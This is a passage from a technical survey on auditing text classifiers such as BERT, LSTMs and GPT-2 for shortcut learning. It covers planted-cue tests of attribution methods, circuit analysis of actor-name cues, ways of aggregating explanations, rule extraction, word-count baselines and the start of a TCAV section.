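Without these checks, a low score for an attribution method would be ambiguous. If the classifier used the cue in only some of the texts, a method that didn't identify the cue as important in the others might be correct.

An auditor can also use the control model to find false alarms, by inserting the cue into a text and explaining the model's prediction. If the method still highlights the cue, it may be reacting to how unusual the token is. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) runs a related test on simple synthetic texts. It inserts the word "peach" into 95% of the test texts of one class but leaves the training data unchanged, so the model can't have learned to link the word to that class. A high score for "peach" is then probably a false alarm. But an unfamiliar word can still shift a prediction, so the auditor should first check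 that inserting it leaves the output about the same.

### Precision at k and mean rank

Precision at *k* is the share of planted tokens among the *k* highest-ranked tokens, where *k* is the number of tokens in the shortcut. For a set *D* of test texts,

precision at *k* = (1 / |*D*|) · Σ |top *k* tokens ∩ planted tokens| / *k*.

Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to see every planted token. The best value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair.

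Suppose one method ranks the example's tokens as "onea", "charming", "zeroa" and then the rest. One of its top two tokens is planted, so its precision is 0.5, and its rank is 3. Another method also starts with "onea" and "charming" but puts "zeroa" last, so its precision is also 0.5 but its rank is 7. In a 200-token review, a similar difference in ranking could mean having to check every word instead of a few to find both planted tokens.

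### Results on BERT and on an LSTM

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. They used two sets of film reviews, SST2 (about 20 tokens per text) and IMDB (about ten times as long), and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each cell below gives the precision for SST2, IMDB and toxicity, in that order. Ranking the tokens at random gives 0.10 or less.

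| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.59 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.31 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients (mask baseline, logits) | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME (3,000 copies) | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |
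| LSTM, gradient norm (L2) | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients (zero baseline, logits) | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.80 / 0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME (3,000 copies) | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

The gradient norm, one of the methods that need the least compute, is nearly perfect on BERT, scoring 0.99 or more in seven of nine cases. On the LSTM, it scores close to 0.5 in six of nine. Gradient times input does poorly on BERT but well on the LSTM, apart from some token-in-context cases. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method recommended for one kind of network will work on another.

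An attribution method's settings matter almost as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking a norm lowers precision from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and others, who used the mean, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

Integrated gradients is just as sensitive to its settings on BERT. With a baseline of zeros, its precision is identical to that of gradient times input in all nine cases, so the extra computation gains nothing. Switching to the mask token raises precision from 0.29 to 0.71 for single tokens in SST2. But if the user then explains probabilities instead of logits, precision for single tokens in the toxicity data drops from 0.69 to 0.27. Using more steps along the path makes little difference. For LIME, going from 100 to 1,000 copies raises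 precision on the same toxicity task from 0.67 to 0.98, and going to 3,000 adds only 0.02.

These results date from 2021 and 2022, and each comes from a single training run, so small differences between cells may be noise.

### Why finding one word doesn't guarantee finding two

Gradient times input on the LSTM finds every single-token shortcut, but its precision falls to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB. The mean rank there is 212, worse than the 161 of a random ordering, so at least one of the shortcut's two tokens must often rank near the bottom, perhaps because it gets a negative score.

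A single-token shortcut changes the output by itself, so any method that measures each word's separate effect can detect it. In a two-token shortcut, neither token decides the output alone, so the method has to divide the credit for a joint effect. LIME, for example, uses a linear model with no term for combinations. In the toy classifier that needs both words, LIME with equal weights gives each word 0.5, whereas a word that decides the output alone would get 1. The signal is half as strong, but the noise from random sampling does not shrink with it. Using more copies should therefore help pairs most, and it does on BERT with IMDB reviews. Going from 100 to 1,000 copies raises precision from 0.44 to 0.70 for ordered pairs, but only from 0.91 to 0.99 for single tokens.

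The LSTM's gradient norm is harder to explain. A method gets a precision of 0.5 if it always finds one token of a pair and misses the other, but in the toy classifier both words have the same gradient. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the architecture is responsible. BERT's residual connections, which carry each token's vector past a layer unchanged, may make its gradients less noisy.

An auditor should therefore plant the kind of shortcut she is worried about. If she suspects that a classifier relies on ratings like "7/10", testing with single-token shortcuts is not enough.

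### Actor names in film reviews

Invented tokens that always determine the label are easy for attribution methods to find. Real cues are rarer, sometimes point to the wrong label, and use words the model already learned in pretraining. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) planted a more realistic cue by using the names of actors in IMDB reviews.

They used software to find actors' names in the reviews and cut each review to two sentences, around a name where possible. In a small part of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced the name with a chosen actor's name of the same gender. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, for example Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. They did this with four pairs of actors and trained a separate classifier for each pair. The classifiers were versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fine-tuned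 to answer a prompt with "A" for negative or "B" for positive.

The test set has about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions: with the original name, with the "positive" actor, and with the "negative" actor. With the planted names in 0.3% of the training reviews, the average accuracy was as follows:

| True sentiment | "Positive" actor | Original name | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
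| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

To measure reliance, Eshuijs and colleagues take the loss of accuracy when the name contradicts the review and average it over the two classes. They call this the anti-correlated accuracy change, or ACAC:

ACAC = ½ · [(84.09 − 54.30) + (69.91 − 33.43)] = ½ · (29.79 + 36.48) ≈ 33.1 points.

A frequency of 0.3% is 72 reviews. (The paper prints 0.03% in one place, but 72 of 24,862 is 0.3%.) Those 72 reviews were enough to make the classifier mislabel about two thirds of the negative reviews that mention the "positive" actor.

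The effect varied widely between names. For negative reviews, the loss was 24 points with Morgan Freeman but 51 with Meryl Streep. At a frequency of 0.1%, two of the "positive" actors lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points, while the other two had almost no effect. At 1%, the classifier got only 1% to 7% of such reviews right. A model may not learn a planted cue, so an experimenter has to check that each trained model has learned it before using that model to judge attribution methods.

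The cue can lower accuracy even when it isn't perfectly reliable. When names were planted at a frequency of 0.1% and only 80% of the reviews containing one had the matching label, accuracy on contradicting reviews fell by 4 points.

A planted shortcut can affect a different model much less. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted the names Freeman and Sandler in 5% of reviews and trained only an output layer on DistilBERT. The ACAC was 18.6 points, well below GPT-2's 33, although the names were about 17 times as common. The names also matched the label less consistently, which may account for part of the gap. Grunenwald and colleagues warn that ACAC can understate reliance because it lets gains in one class offset losses in the other. If accuracy fell by 20 points in one class and rose by 16 in the other, the ACAC would be only 2, so an auditor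 should look at each class separately.

### How patching located the attention heads

Eshuijs and colleagues also wanted to know where in GPT-2 a name takes effect. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and an MLP, a small network, processes each token's vector separately. To find the components responsible, they used a technique called path patching on 200 positive reviews with the "negative" actor:

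1. Run the classifier on the review and record the difference between the logits for "A" and "B".
2. Replace the actor with a random name of the same gender and length in tokens, run the classifier again, and store the activations of every component.
3. Return to the original review, but give one component the activation stored in step 2. If the logit difference changes a lot, that component carries the effect of the name.

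Path patching also controls which later components receive the replacement, so the experimenter can separate a direct effect on the output from an effect through other components.

Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads in the last layers, above all head 2 in layer 11. This head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the prediction towards a label. A second round of patching showed that what these heads received from the name came mainly from MLPs, especially the one in the first layer. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve information about the actor, and the late heads copy it to the end of the prompt, where the classifier makes its prediction.

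They tested this account by transplanting only these activations from the "negative" actor into reviews with a random name. On positive reviews, accuracy fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the actual name was present. The route they found therefore explains a little over half of the effect, and other parts of the network must account for the rest. The route was also less distinct for rarer names. At the lowest frequencies, patching involved more components, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names.

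### Head-based attribution against LIME and integrated gradients

The patching results suggested a new attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output shifts the logit difference by more than a threshold, then traces each shift back to individual tokens:

HTA*_i* = Σ *A_i* · LD(*x_i* *W*).

The sum runs over the selected heads. *A_i* is a head's attention weight from the last position to token *i*, *x_i* is that token's vector on entering the layer, and *W* is the matrix that determines what the head would copy from that vector. LD is the resulting difference between the two label logits. For example, if a head's attention weight on "Sandler" is 0.6 and the copied vector would favour "negative" by 5 logits, this head adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 to the name's score.

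To compare HTA with LIME and integrated gradients, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews for each model. They scored the "negative" actor's name in one version of each review and a random name in another. They ignored the sign of the scores and combined the scores of a name's tokens by taking either the sum or the maximum. A good method should score the "negative" actor's name clearly higher than the random name.

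They summarised the results with two measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted name scores higher than a randomly chosen other name, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that the two groups don't overlap. Cohen's *d* measures the distance between the groups:

*d* = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean scores of the groups and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. The second measure is useful when AUROC is close to its maximum. If the scores follow bell curves, a *d* of 3 gives an AUROC of 0.98 and a *d* of 6 gives 1.00. These look almost the same, but the larger gap makes it much easier to choose a cut-off from a few examples.

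HTA and LIME had similar AUROC values and both beat integrated gradients, but HTA did better than LIME on Cohen's *d*. HTA also needs far less compute because it runs the classifier once per text, while LIME needed 1,000 or 3,000 runs (the paper gives both numbers).

This comparison favours HTA in some ways. Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes planted names, then tested it on planted names in GPT-2. They also left out the gradient norm, the best method on BERT, so we can't tell from their results whether HTA would beat it. HTA finds the position where evidence for a label has accumulated, which may not be the word that the evidence came from. In a review ending in "4/10", it gives the high score to "10". If the model combines the meaning of a whole sentence at the full stop, HTA may highlight the full stop.

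Eshuijs and colleagues also weakened the shortcut by switching off the selected heads, a procedure called ablation. The ACAC fell from 30 to 6 points, while accuracy on reviews with the original names changed by less than one point. The accuracies match those of the model trained with Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage, so this appears to be a result for one pair of actors. After ablation, accuracy on positive reviews with Cage's name was almost back to normal, at 81.4% compared with 82.2% for the original names, but accuracy on negative reviews with Hanks's name was still 11 points lower than with the original names.

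### Planting a style or a concept

A name appears at a specific place in the text, so an experimenter can check whether a method highlights it. Zhou and colleagues did this with SHAP for the word "honestly", which they had planted in Yelp reviews with high ratings. In 100 test reviews, the word's average score towards five stars was 1.58, compared with −0.01 for other tokens. They did not repeat the test for their style shortcuts, which are spread over the whole text. Sparse autoencoders and tests of named concepts are meant for such cues, so an experimenter has to plant a style or a concept to judge them.

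Zhou and colleagues planted styles by having a Llama model rewrite the texts. For the emotion task, the probability of a formal version was 0% for neutral texts, 33% for amusement, 67% for joy and 100% for excitement, and the remaining texts got a casual version. They multiplied these probabilities by a strength λ between 0 and 1. The table shows how many points of accuracy BERT lost on the test set with the reversed pairing:

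| Planted cue | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 71.2 | 30.8 | 5.5 |
| Formal or casual language | 58.8 | 23.0 | 12.6 |
| The manner of Shakespeare or of Hemingway | 55.0 | 36.3 | 18.6 |

The single-word shortcut does the most damage at full strength, but both style shortcuts do more at λ = 0.6. A test that uses only perfect correlations could therefore give the wrong idea of which shortcuts matter in real data.

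The model that rewrites the texts may fail to produce the intended style, as it did for some rewrites in the misinformation study, or it may change the meaning. A GPT-4 model rated the rewritten texts at 4 or more out of 5 for preserving meaning and attitude, but Zhou and colleagues concede that the true label of a lukewarm review may have changed.

An experimenter can plant a shortcut in real texts without rewriting them, by combining or selecting them. To plant a concept in beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues joined each comment on taste and feel to a real comment on aroma or appearance. Grunenwald and colleagues selected biographies from an existing collection so that gender matched the stereotype of the profession in 99% of one half of the training data and 80% of the other half. They reversed the pairing completely in the test data. An ordinary classifier then got 8.4% right when separating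 attorneys from paralegals, but 77.3% when separating rappers from paralegals. Accuracy averaged 28.3% over five pairs of similar professions and 58.4% over five pairs of dissimilar ones, probably because a classifier relies less on gender when the professions are easy to tell apart.

The checks also have to change when the shortcut is a style instead of invented tokens. With invented tokens, the control model should be at chance because the cue overrides the content of the text. For a planted style, a suitable control is a classifier trained on rewritten texts whose style was assigned at random. It should do equally well on the normal and reversed test sets, since the text still supports its label. If it does worse on the reversed set, the rewriting has probably damaged the texts.

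It can also be unclear what the classifier has learned. A model trained on formal and casual texts might respond to formality in general or just to "damn" and a few other words. In their test with country and city names, Zhou and colleagues dealt with this problem by using different names in training and testing. BERT still did much worse on the reversed set, so it must have learned something about the two categories beyond the particular names.

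Precision at *k* doesn't work when the planted shortcut is a style, because there are no planted tokens to count. Instead, a technique should give the planted property a high score in the classifier that relies on it and a low score in the control model. A stricter test trains several classifiers with cues of increasing strength and checks whether the scores rise with cue strength. *Hide and Seek* (2026) did this with images. Its own method's scores correlated with reliance on the shortcut at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A rival method based on concept activation vectors had a correlation of −0.84 on one of them, so its scores tended to fall as reliance grew. The same ranking may not hold for text.

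*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attribution on the features of a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 by altering the test sentences instead of the training data. It used pairs of film-review sentences with a known difference in sentiment. The attribution scores identified the features affected by inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.792, but the AUROC for deleted sentiment was 0.520, barely better than guessing.

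## Combining word scores into a picture of the whole model

An attribution method gives one score for each word in each text. For 10,000 reviews of 200 words each, that makes two million scores, so an auditor needs a summary, usually a ranked list of words. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) notes that many common tools rank inputs by their mean absolute score, although local methods were not designed to give a global view. Researchers have also averaged LIME and SHAP scores for classifiers of code and network traffic. Which words rank highest depends heavily on how the scores are combined.

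### Averages, sums and absolute values

Suppose positive scores push a film review towards the label "positive". The word "luminous" occurs in one review, where it scores 0.24. "Spielberg" occurs in 60 reviews, and its scores are always positive and average 0.05. "Funny" also occurs in 60 reviews. It scores 0.20 in half of them and −0.20 in the other half, perhaps because those reviews contain the phrase "not funny".

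| Statistic | "luminous" | "Spielberg" | "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Sum of scores | 0.24 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 0.24 | 3.0 | 12.0 |

"Luminous" ranks first by mean score, "Spielberg" by sum, and "funny" by sum of absolute scores. "Funny" ranks last by both mean and sum because its positive and negative scores cancel out, although it affects individual predictions four times as strongly as "Spielberg".

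Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that summing a word's scores favours words like "the", which collect a little noise in every text, while averaging them favours words that happened to score highly once. If a program averages over all 10,000 reviews and counts a missing word as zero, it divides every sum by the same number, so the mean ranks words in the same order as the sum. The auditor should therefore check which texts her software averages over.

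A minimum count removes one-off words. Mor and colleagues drop words that occur fewer than five times, but five is low. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% confidence interval for its mean is ±0.12 with five texts and ±0.03 with 60. A mean of 0.05 over five texts could therefore easily be noise. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 takes about 18 texts, so a minimum of 20 is a better default.

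For each word above the minimum, the auditor should report the number of texts, the mean score with its interval, and the mean absolute score. A word like "funny" then stands out because its mean score is near zero but its mean absolute score is not. She should keep the rarer words in a separate list instead of deleting them. The actors' names that misled GPT-2 appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, so a sample of 1,000 would include about three such reviews. She can search for more texts that contain a rare word to get a reliable mean for it.

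### Weighting words by class

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, tried to suppress common words without promoting rare ones. Their starting point is the importance score that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed along with LIME. For word *j* with score *W_ij* in text *i*, it is

*I_j* = √(Σ*_i* |*W_ij*|).

The square root does not change the ranking. Van der Linden and colleagues compute the same quantity separately for the texts that the classifier assigns to each class *c*, then divide by the total over all classes to get shares *p_cj*. The entropy of these shares measures how evenly the word's importance is spread:

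*H_j* = −Σ*_c* *p_cj* log *p_cj*.

The final score gives the most weight to words that matter for one class only:

(1 − (*H_j* − *H*_min) / (*H*_max − *H*_min)) · *I_j*,

where *H*_min and *H*_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. With 20 classes, a word that matters for one class has an entropy of 0, a word that matters equally for two has 0.69, and a word spread evenly over all 20 has 3.0. If those are the extremes, the weights are 1, 0.77 and 0, so "the" disappears and "pitcher" stays. With only two classes, the method can hide a word like "funny". If the reviews with positive scores get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative", its importance is split evenly and its weight is 0.

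Van der Linden and colleagues tested these statistics with LIME scores on two classifiers, an LSTM for short reviews and a convolutional network for newsgroup posts on 20 topics. They removed the highest-ranked words from each text one by one and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Ranking words by LIME's own importance score lowered the probability only slightly more than removing words at random. The mean absolute score did slightly better than the class-weighted score on the reviews. The class-weighted score did better on the newsgroup posts, by a larger margin, probably because a word that is decisive for baseball also occurs in posts on other topics, where low scores reduce its mean.

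Mor and colleagues later found almost the reverse. They explained DeBERTa's predictions on tweets and Amazon reviews with a method called Anchor. A word is an anchor if keeping it nearly always preserves the prediction when the other words are replaced with plausible alternatives. In this setting the average did worst, while LIME's importance score and the class-weighted score did well.

The two tests measure different things, which may explain why their results disagree. Van der Linden and colleagues remove words from every text, starting with the text's highest-ranked word. If words are ranked by summed scores, that word would often be "the", and removing it has little effect. Mor and colleagues remove only the top 20 words on the global list. Texts without those words stay unchanged, so a list of rare words scores badly even if each word strongly affects predictions where it occurs. An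 auditor needs the second test to find the cues that affect the most predictions. The first is closer to what she needs for finding rare but strong cues.

Mor and colleagues also propose a statistic of their own. With their settings, it ranks a word by

2 · (its share of all anchors in a class) − (its share of all non-anchors in that class).

A word that makes up 3% of the anchors and 0.5% of the rest scores 0.055. If "the" makes up 2% of the anchors and 5% of the rest, it scores −0.01. A word that appears once among 10,000 anchors scores about 0.0002. For a classifier that detects spam reviews of kitchen products, the top spam words by this score are "great", "love" and "best". The top words by the average are "castle", "boys" and "visited", and those by LIME's importance score include "great" along with "and", "my" and "I".

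Some of the listed words had a large effect when Mor and colleagues inserted them. In toy reviews, "small" was a top word for the non-spam class. Adding "It is just a small item" to every spam review cut accuracy by 60 points, compared with 8 points when "usual" replaced "small". The researchers wrote these sentences by hand, so the examples don't show how many of the listed words would have such a large effect.

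### Choosing a few texts to read

A word list hides the contexts that would explain a word like "funny". SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, instead chooses a few texts for the auditor to read with their explanations. She sets a budget *B*, the number of texts she has time for, and the method looks for the set *V* of at most *B* texts with the greatest coverage:

*c*(*V*) = Σ*_j* *I_j* · 1[at least one text in *V* has a nonzero score for word *j*].

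The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so each word adds its importance once, however many of the chosen texts contain it. Finding the best set is too slow for large collections. SP-LIME therefore starts with no texts and repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage the most, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage.

In the example above, the importance scores are √0.24 = 0.49 for "luminous", √3 = 1.73 for "Spielberg" and √12 = 3.46 for "funny". If these are the only words with scores, a review with both "Spielberg" and "funny" comes first, with a coverage of 5.20. A second review with the same words would not increase the coverage, so the review with "luminous" comes next.

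Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME in 2016 by asking people without expertise in machine learning to choose between two versions of their newsgroup classifier for Christianity and atheism. The original classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, but 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The other version, trained after the researchers removed many misleading words, classified 88.6% of the posts and 69.0% of the pages correctly. Each person saw six texts with six highlighted words each. People chose the classifier that did better on the websites more often when SP-LIME selected the texts than when the texts were picked at random.

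SP-LIME has two weaknesses for an audit. It counts a word as covered after one text, so the auditor may see "funny" in a favourable review and never learn that the word can also push the classifier towards a negative prediction. A rare shortcut adds little coverage, so it may not appear in the limited number of texts SP-LIME selects. Van der Linden and colleagues also object that the original experiments compared SP-LIME only with random choice, which doesn't establish how well the chosen texts represent the classifier's behaviour.

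### Grouping similar explanations

Another approach sorts explanations into groups, so that the auditor can read one summary per group. Suppose that LIME has produced a list of word scores ω*_i* for each text *i*. A clustering method can replace these with smoothed lists θ*_i* that minimise

Σ*_i* ‖ω*_i* − θ*_i*‖² + β Σ*_{i<j}* *w_ij* ‖θ*_i* − θ*_j*‖,

where *w_ij* says how strongly texts *i* and *j* should pull together. At β = 0, every text keeps its own explanation. As β grows, the lists merge into groups and finally into a single list for the whole dataset. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) treats this as a baseline, because nothing in the formula keeps the merged explanations true to the classifier. Its own method fits the explanations and the groups together, so it penalises a merged explanation that predicts the classifier's outputs badly.

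Recent studies on images and audio show what grouping can reveal, though neither tests text. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) criticise an earlier method that clusters heatmaps of important pixels. That method compares pixels by position, so it would probably put watermarks in different corners into different clusters. Hinns and Martens instead divide each image into named parts, such as "eyes" or "watermark", and average the scores for each part across images.

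They tested this on classifiers that separate horses from zebras, after adding watermarks to some of the zebra images in the training data. The scores clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebra images had one, earlier than accuracy did. The gap in accuracy between test images with and without watermarks stayed small until 25%. But the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves, and an auditor who didn't suspect watermarks might have left it out.

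*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method that avoids such a list. The researchers cut out the moments that most influenced each prediction and had six audio-language models describe them. A language model then merged the descriptions of 30 clips per class into recurring concepts, and the researchers kept those on which at least three of the six models agreed. In four of the five cases they set up, the classifier had learned a shortcut, such as treating laughter as a sign of applause. The method identified three of these shortcuts, but for the fourth, wind as a sign of birds, it produced only "continuous sound". None of the three identified shortcuts appeared for the control models, but the descriptions included mistakes, such as "explosion" for applause. A similar method could summarise highlighted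 phrases in text, but its summaries would need the same checks.

### Extracting rules

A rule can describe a phrase that single-word scores break up. *DISCO*, a method from Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, searches for rules of the form "if the text contains this phrase, the classifier predicts this label". It works in three steps:

1. Find all word sequences that occur often in the training data, for example at least 100 times.
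2. Keep sequences that go with one of the classifier's predictions. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information, log(*P*(*y* | *s*) / *P*(*y*)) / −log *P*(*s*, *y*), where *s* is the sequence and *y* the predicted label. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they always occur together.
3. Insert each remaining sequence into neutral contexts, which are pieces of training texts that leave the classifier undecided. Keep the rule if the average probability of its label is above 0.7.

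The third step checks whether a phrase itself affects the prediction. A phrase such as "because he's" may be associated with negative predictions only because it tends to appear in reviews that are negative for other reasons. BERT still predicted "negative" when the phrase appeared in neutral contexts, where those reasons are absent, so the phrase itself had an effect.

The share of candidates that the check rejected varied widely across the four datasets. SST-2 and Movies contain film reviews, MultiRC contains reading-comprehension questions with answers to judge, and CLIMATE-FEVER pairs climate claims with documents that may be relevant.

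| Dataset | Frequent sequences | Linked to a prediction | Passed the causal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 350 | 228 | 154 |
| SST-2 | 125 | 67 | 17 |
| MultiRC | 547 | 130 | 127 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 272 | 79 | 77 |

Zhang and colleagues also planted phrases such as "this review is crawled" in 20% or 80% of the training texts. When 80% of the texts contained a planted phrase and 90% of those had the matching label, *DISCO* found all the phrases except on SST-2. These cues are very common and obvious, so the result is little evidence that *DISCO* would find a name that appears in 0.3% of reviews. The test texts contained no planted phrases, so accuracy on them doesn't show whether the classifier relied on a phrase that *DISCO* missed.

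The neutral contexts have limits too. One generated text begins "while because he's laughing at the movie", which is ungrammatical, so the classifier may be reacting to odd input. A phrase that changes the prediction on a neutral text may have no effect on a review with strong evidence for the other label. A rule that passes is also not necessarily a shortcut, since "the best movie" is a good reason to predict "positive". When four machine learning developers judged which rules were wrong reasons for a prediction, they agreed completely on MultiRC, but on SST-2 their agreement about an LSTM's rules was no better than chance.

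### Filtering out the legitimate words

The top of a sentiment classifier's list is mostly words like "terrific", which the auditor doesn't need to investigate. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a pipeline for removing them automatically.

The first step averages BERT's attention scores for each word over a dataset, takes the logarithm, and subtracts λ / log(1 + *n*), where *n* is the word's frequency. This penalty lowers the scores of rare words gradually, without a fixed minimum count. The second step runs the same classifier on a different dataset and compares the rankings. "Great" should matter for both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films. But a legitimate word can also matter in only one domain, as "delicious" does for restaurants, so the third step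 replaces each remaining word with near-synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, the pipeline treats the word as legitimate and drops it from the list of possible shortcuts.

Annotators then judged whether each of the top 50 words really determines the sentiment of the sentences that contain it. The table shows the share of these words they considered shortcuts.

| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
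|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The filters save the auditor work, but the annotators judged only whether a word is a good reason for a label and could not see whether the classifier relies on it. Using integrated gradients instead of attention in the first step gave similar results (34% on SST-2 and 60% on Yelp).

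A case with a known answer is more convincing. Wang and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that separates surgeons from physicians, trained on data that strongly linked gender to profession. Six of the method's top ten words were gendered, such as "she" and "Mrs.", and its top 50 included 9 of the 12 gendered words the researchers were looking for. Retraining with the identified words masked reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 0.9 percentage points, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Accuracy for men also fell slightly.

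Both filters can discard real shortcuts. A rating such as "10/10" may predict the label in both film and product reviews, so comparing datasets would treat it as legitimate. Replacing words misses shortcuts that involve a whole category. If a classifier treats any city name as a sign of one label, swapping one city for another does not change the prediction.

### Counting words against the model's predictions

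All these methods should have to beat a much cheaper one. The auditor runs the classifier once on every text and computes, for each word *w* and class *c*,

(number of texts with *w* that the classifier assigns to *c*) / (number of texts with *w*).

She then compares this share with the class's share of all predictions. If the classifier labels half of all reviews positive but 54 of the 60 that mention Spielberg, the name is worth investigating. LIME would need 1,000 or more runs of the classifier per review. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to run Anchor on 10,000 texts before they optimised the code.

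Counts also need a minimum frequency. If a word has no connection to the label and occurs in five reviews, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five are positive. Among 1,000 such words, about 31 would get a perfect score by luck.

The evidence that attribution improves on this baseline is limited. Mor and colleagues found that their own statistic performed better than word counts. Van der Linden and colleagues compared their statistics only with random removal, and Wang and colleagues compared the pipeline with its own earlier steps. The first two steps of *DISCO* amount to counting phrases against predictions, and Zhang and colleagues measured how well the resulting rules agreed with LIME's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. On Movies, agreement was 0.923 for counts alone and 0.913 after the causal check. On MultiRC, it was 0.885 for counts alone and 0.902 after the check. The causal check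 made almost no difference by this measure, though agreement with LIME does not prove that a rule is right.

Counts would also have revealed the best-known shortcut found with LIME, because an accurate classifier would have assigned nearly all posts with the header word "Posting" to the atheism class. But counts can't separate a word that affects the prediction from words that occur alongside it. "Posting" and "Host" occur in the same headers, so the share of posts assigned to atheism would be similar for both words even if the classifier used only one of them.

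It therefore makes sense to start with counts and use the computing time to run attribution on the words they flag. A word with a high share but low attribution scores may only accompany the real cue, or it may be one of several redundant cues that deletion scores miss. A word with high attribution scores but an ordinary share may have an effect that depends on context, as "funny" does.

### What no word list can show

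A list of single words doesn't show how words combine. When two words appear in the same text, each gets the same Shapley value whether the classifier needs both or either one is enough, and averaging over thousands of such texts doesn't reveal the difference. Rules over phrases, such as those from *DISCO*, capture some combinations, but Zhang and colleagues tested only consecutive words.

Other shortcuts, such as predicting entailment from word overlap, aren't tied to particular words. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) finds that pretrained models can overcome the overlap pattern by learning from the few training pairs that contradict it, but still fail when there are too few of them. A word list would not reveal such a shortcut, because its influence is spread over the whole vocabulary and no word stands out. For example,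 "doctor" counts as evidence in a pair where both sentences contain it, but not in a pair where only one does.

A ranked list of words can also miss a classifier's reliance on style. A classifier that relies on formal language may respond slightly to "regarding", "therefore" and long sentences, with no single word scoring high enough to reach the top of the list. To detect this, the auditor needs a score for formality itself, either as a concept she names in advance or as a feature that a sparse autoencoder learns.

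## Testing concepts that the auditor names

An auditor can get a score for formality by defining it through examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It was developed for images, where it can test whether a classifier associates stripes with zebras, for example.

### How TCAV works

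Suppose the auditor suspects that a sentiment classifier treats formal language as a sign of a positive review. TCAV takes six steps:

1. Collect formal reviews and a set of random reviews. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only about 30 images.
2. Choose a layer, run the sentiment classifier on both sets, and store the activations.
3. Train a second, linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the vector of length 1 that stands at right angles to it, pointing towards the formal reviews, is the concept activation vector (CAV), *v*.
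4. For each review *x* in the positive class, compute the directional derivative *S*(*x*) = ∇*h_c*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*. Here *a*(*x*) is the activation at the chosen layer, and *h_c* is the part of the sentiment classifier that turns it into the class score.
5. Report the share of these reviews for which *S*(*x*) is above zero. This share is the TCAV score.
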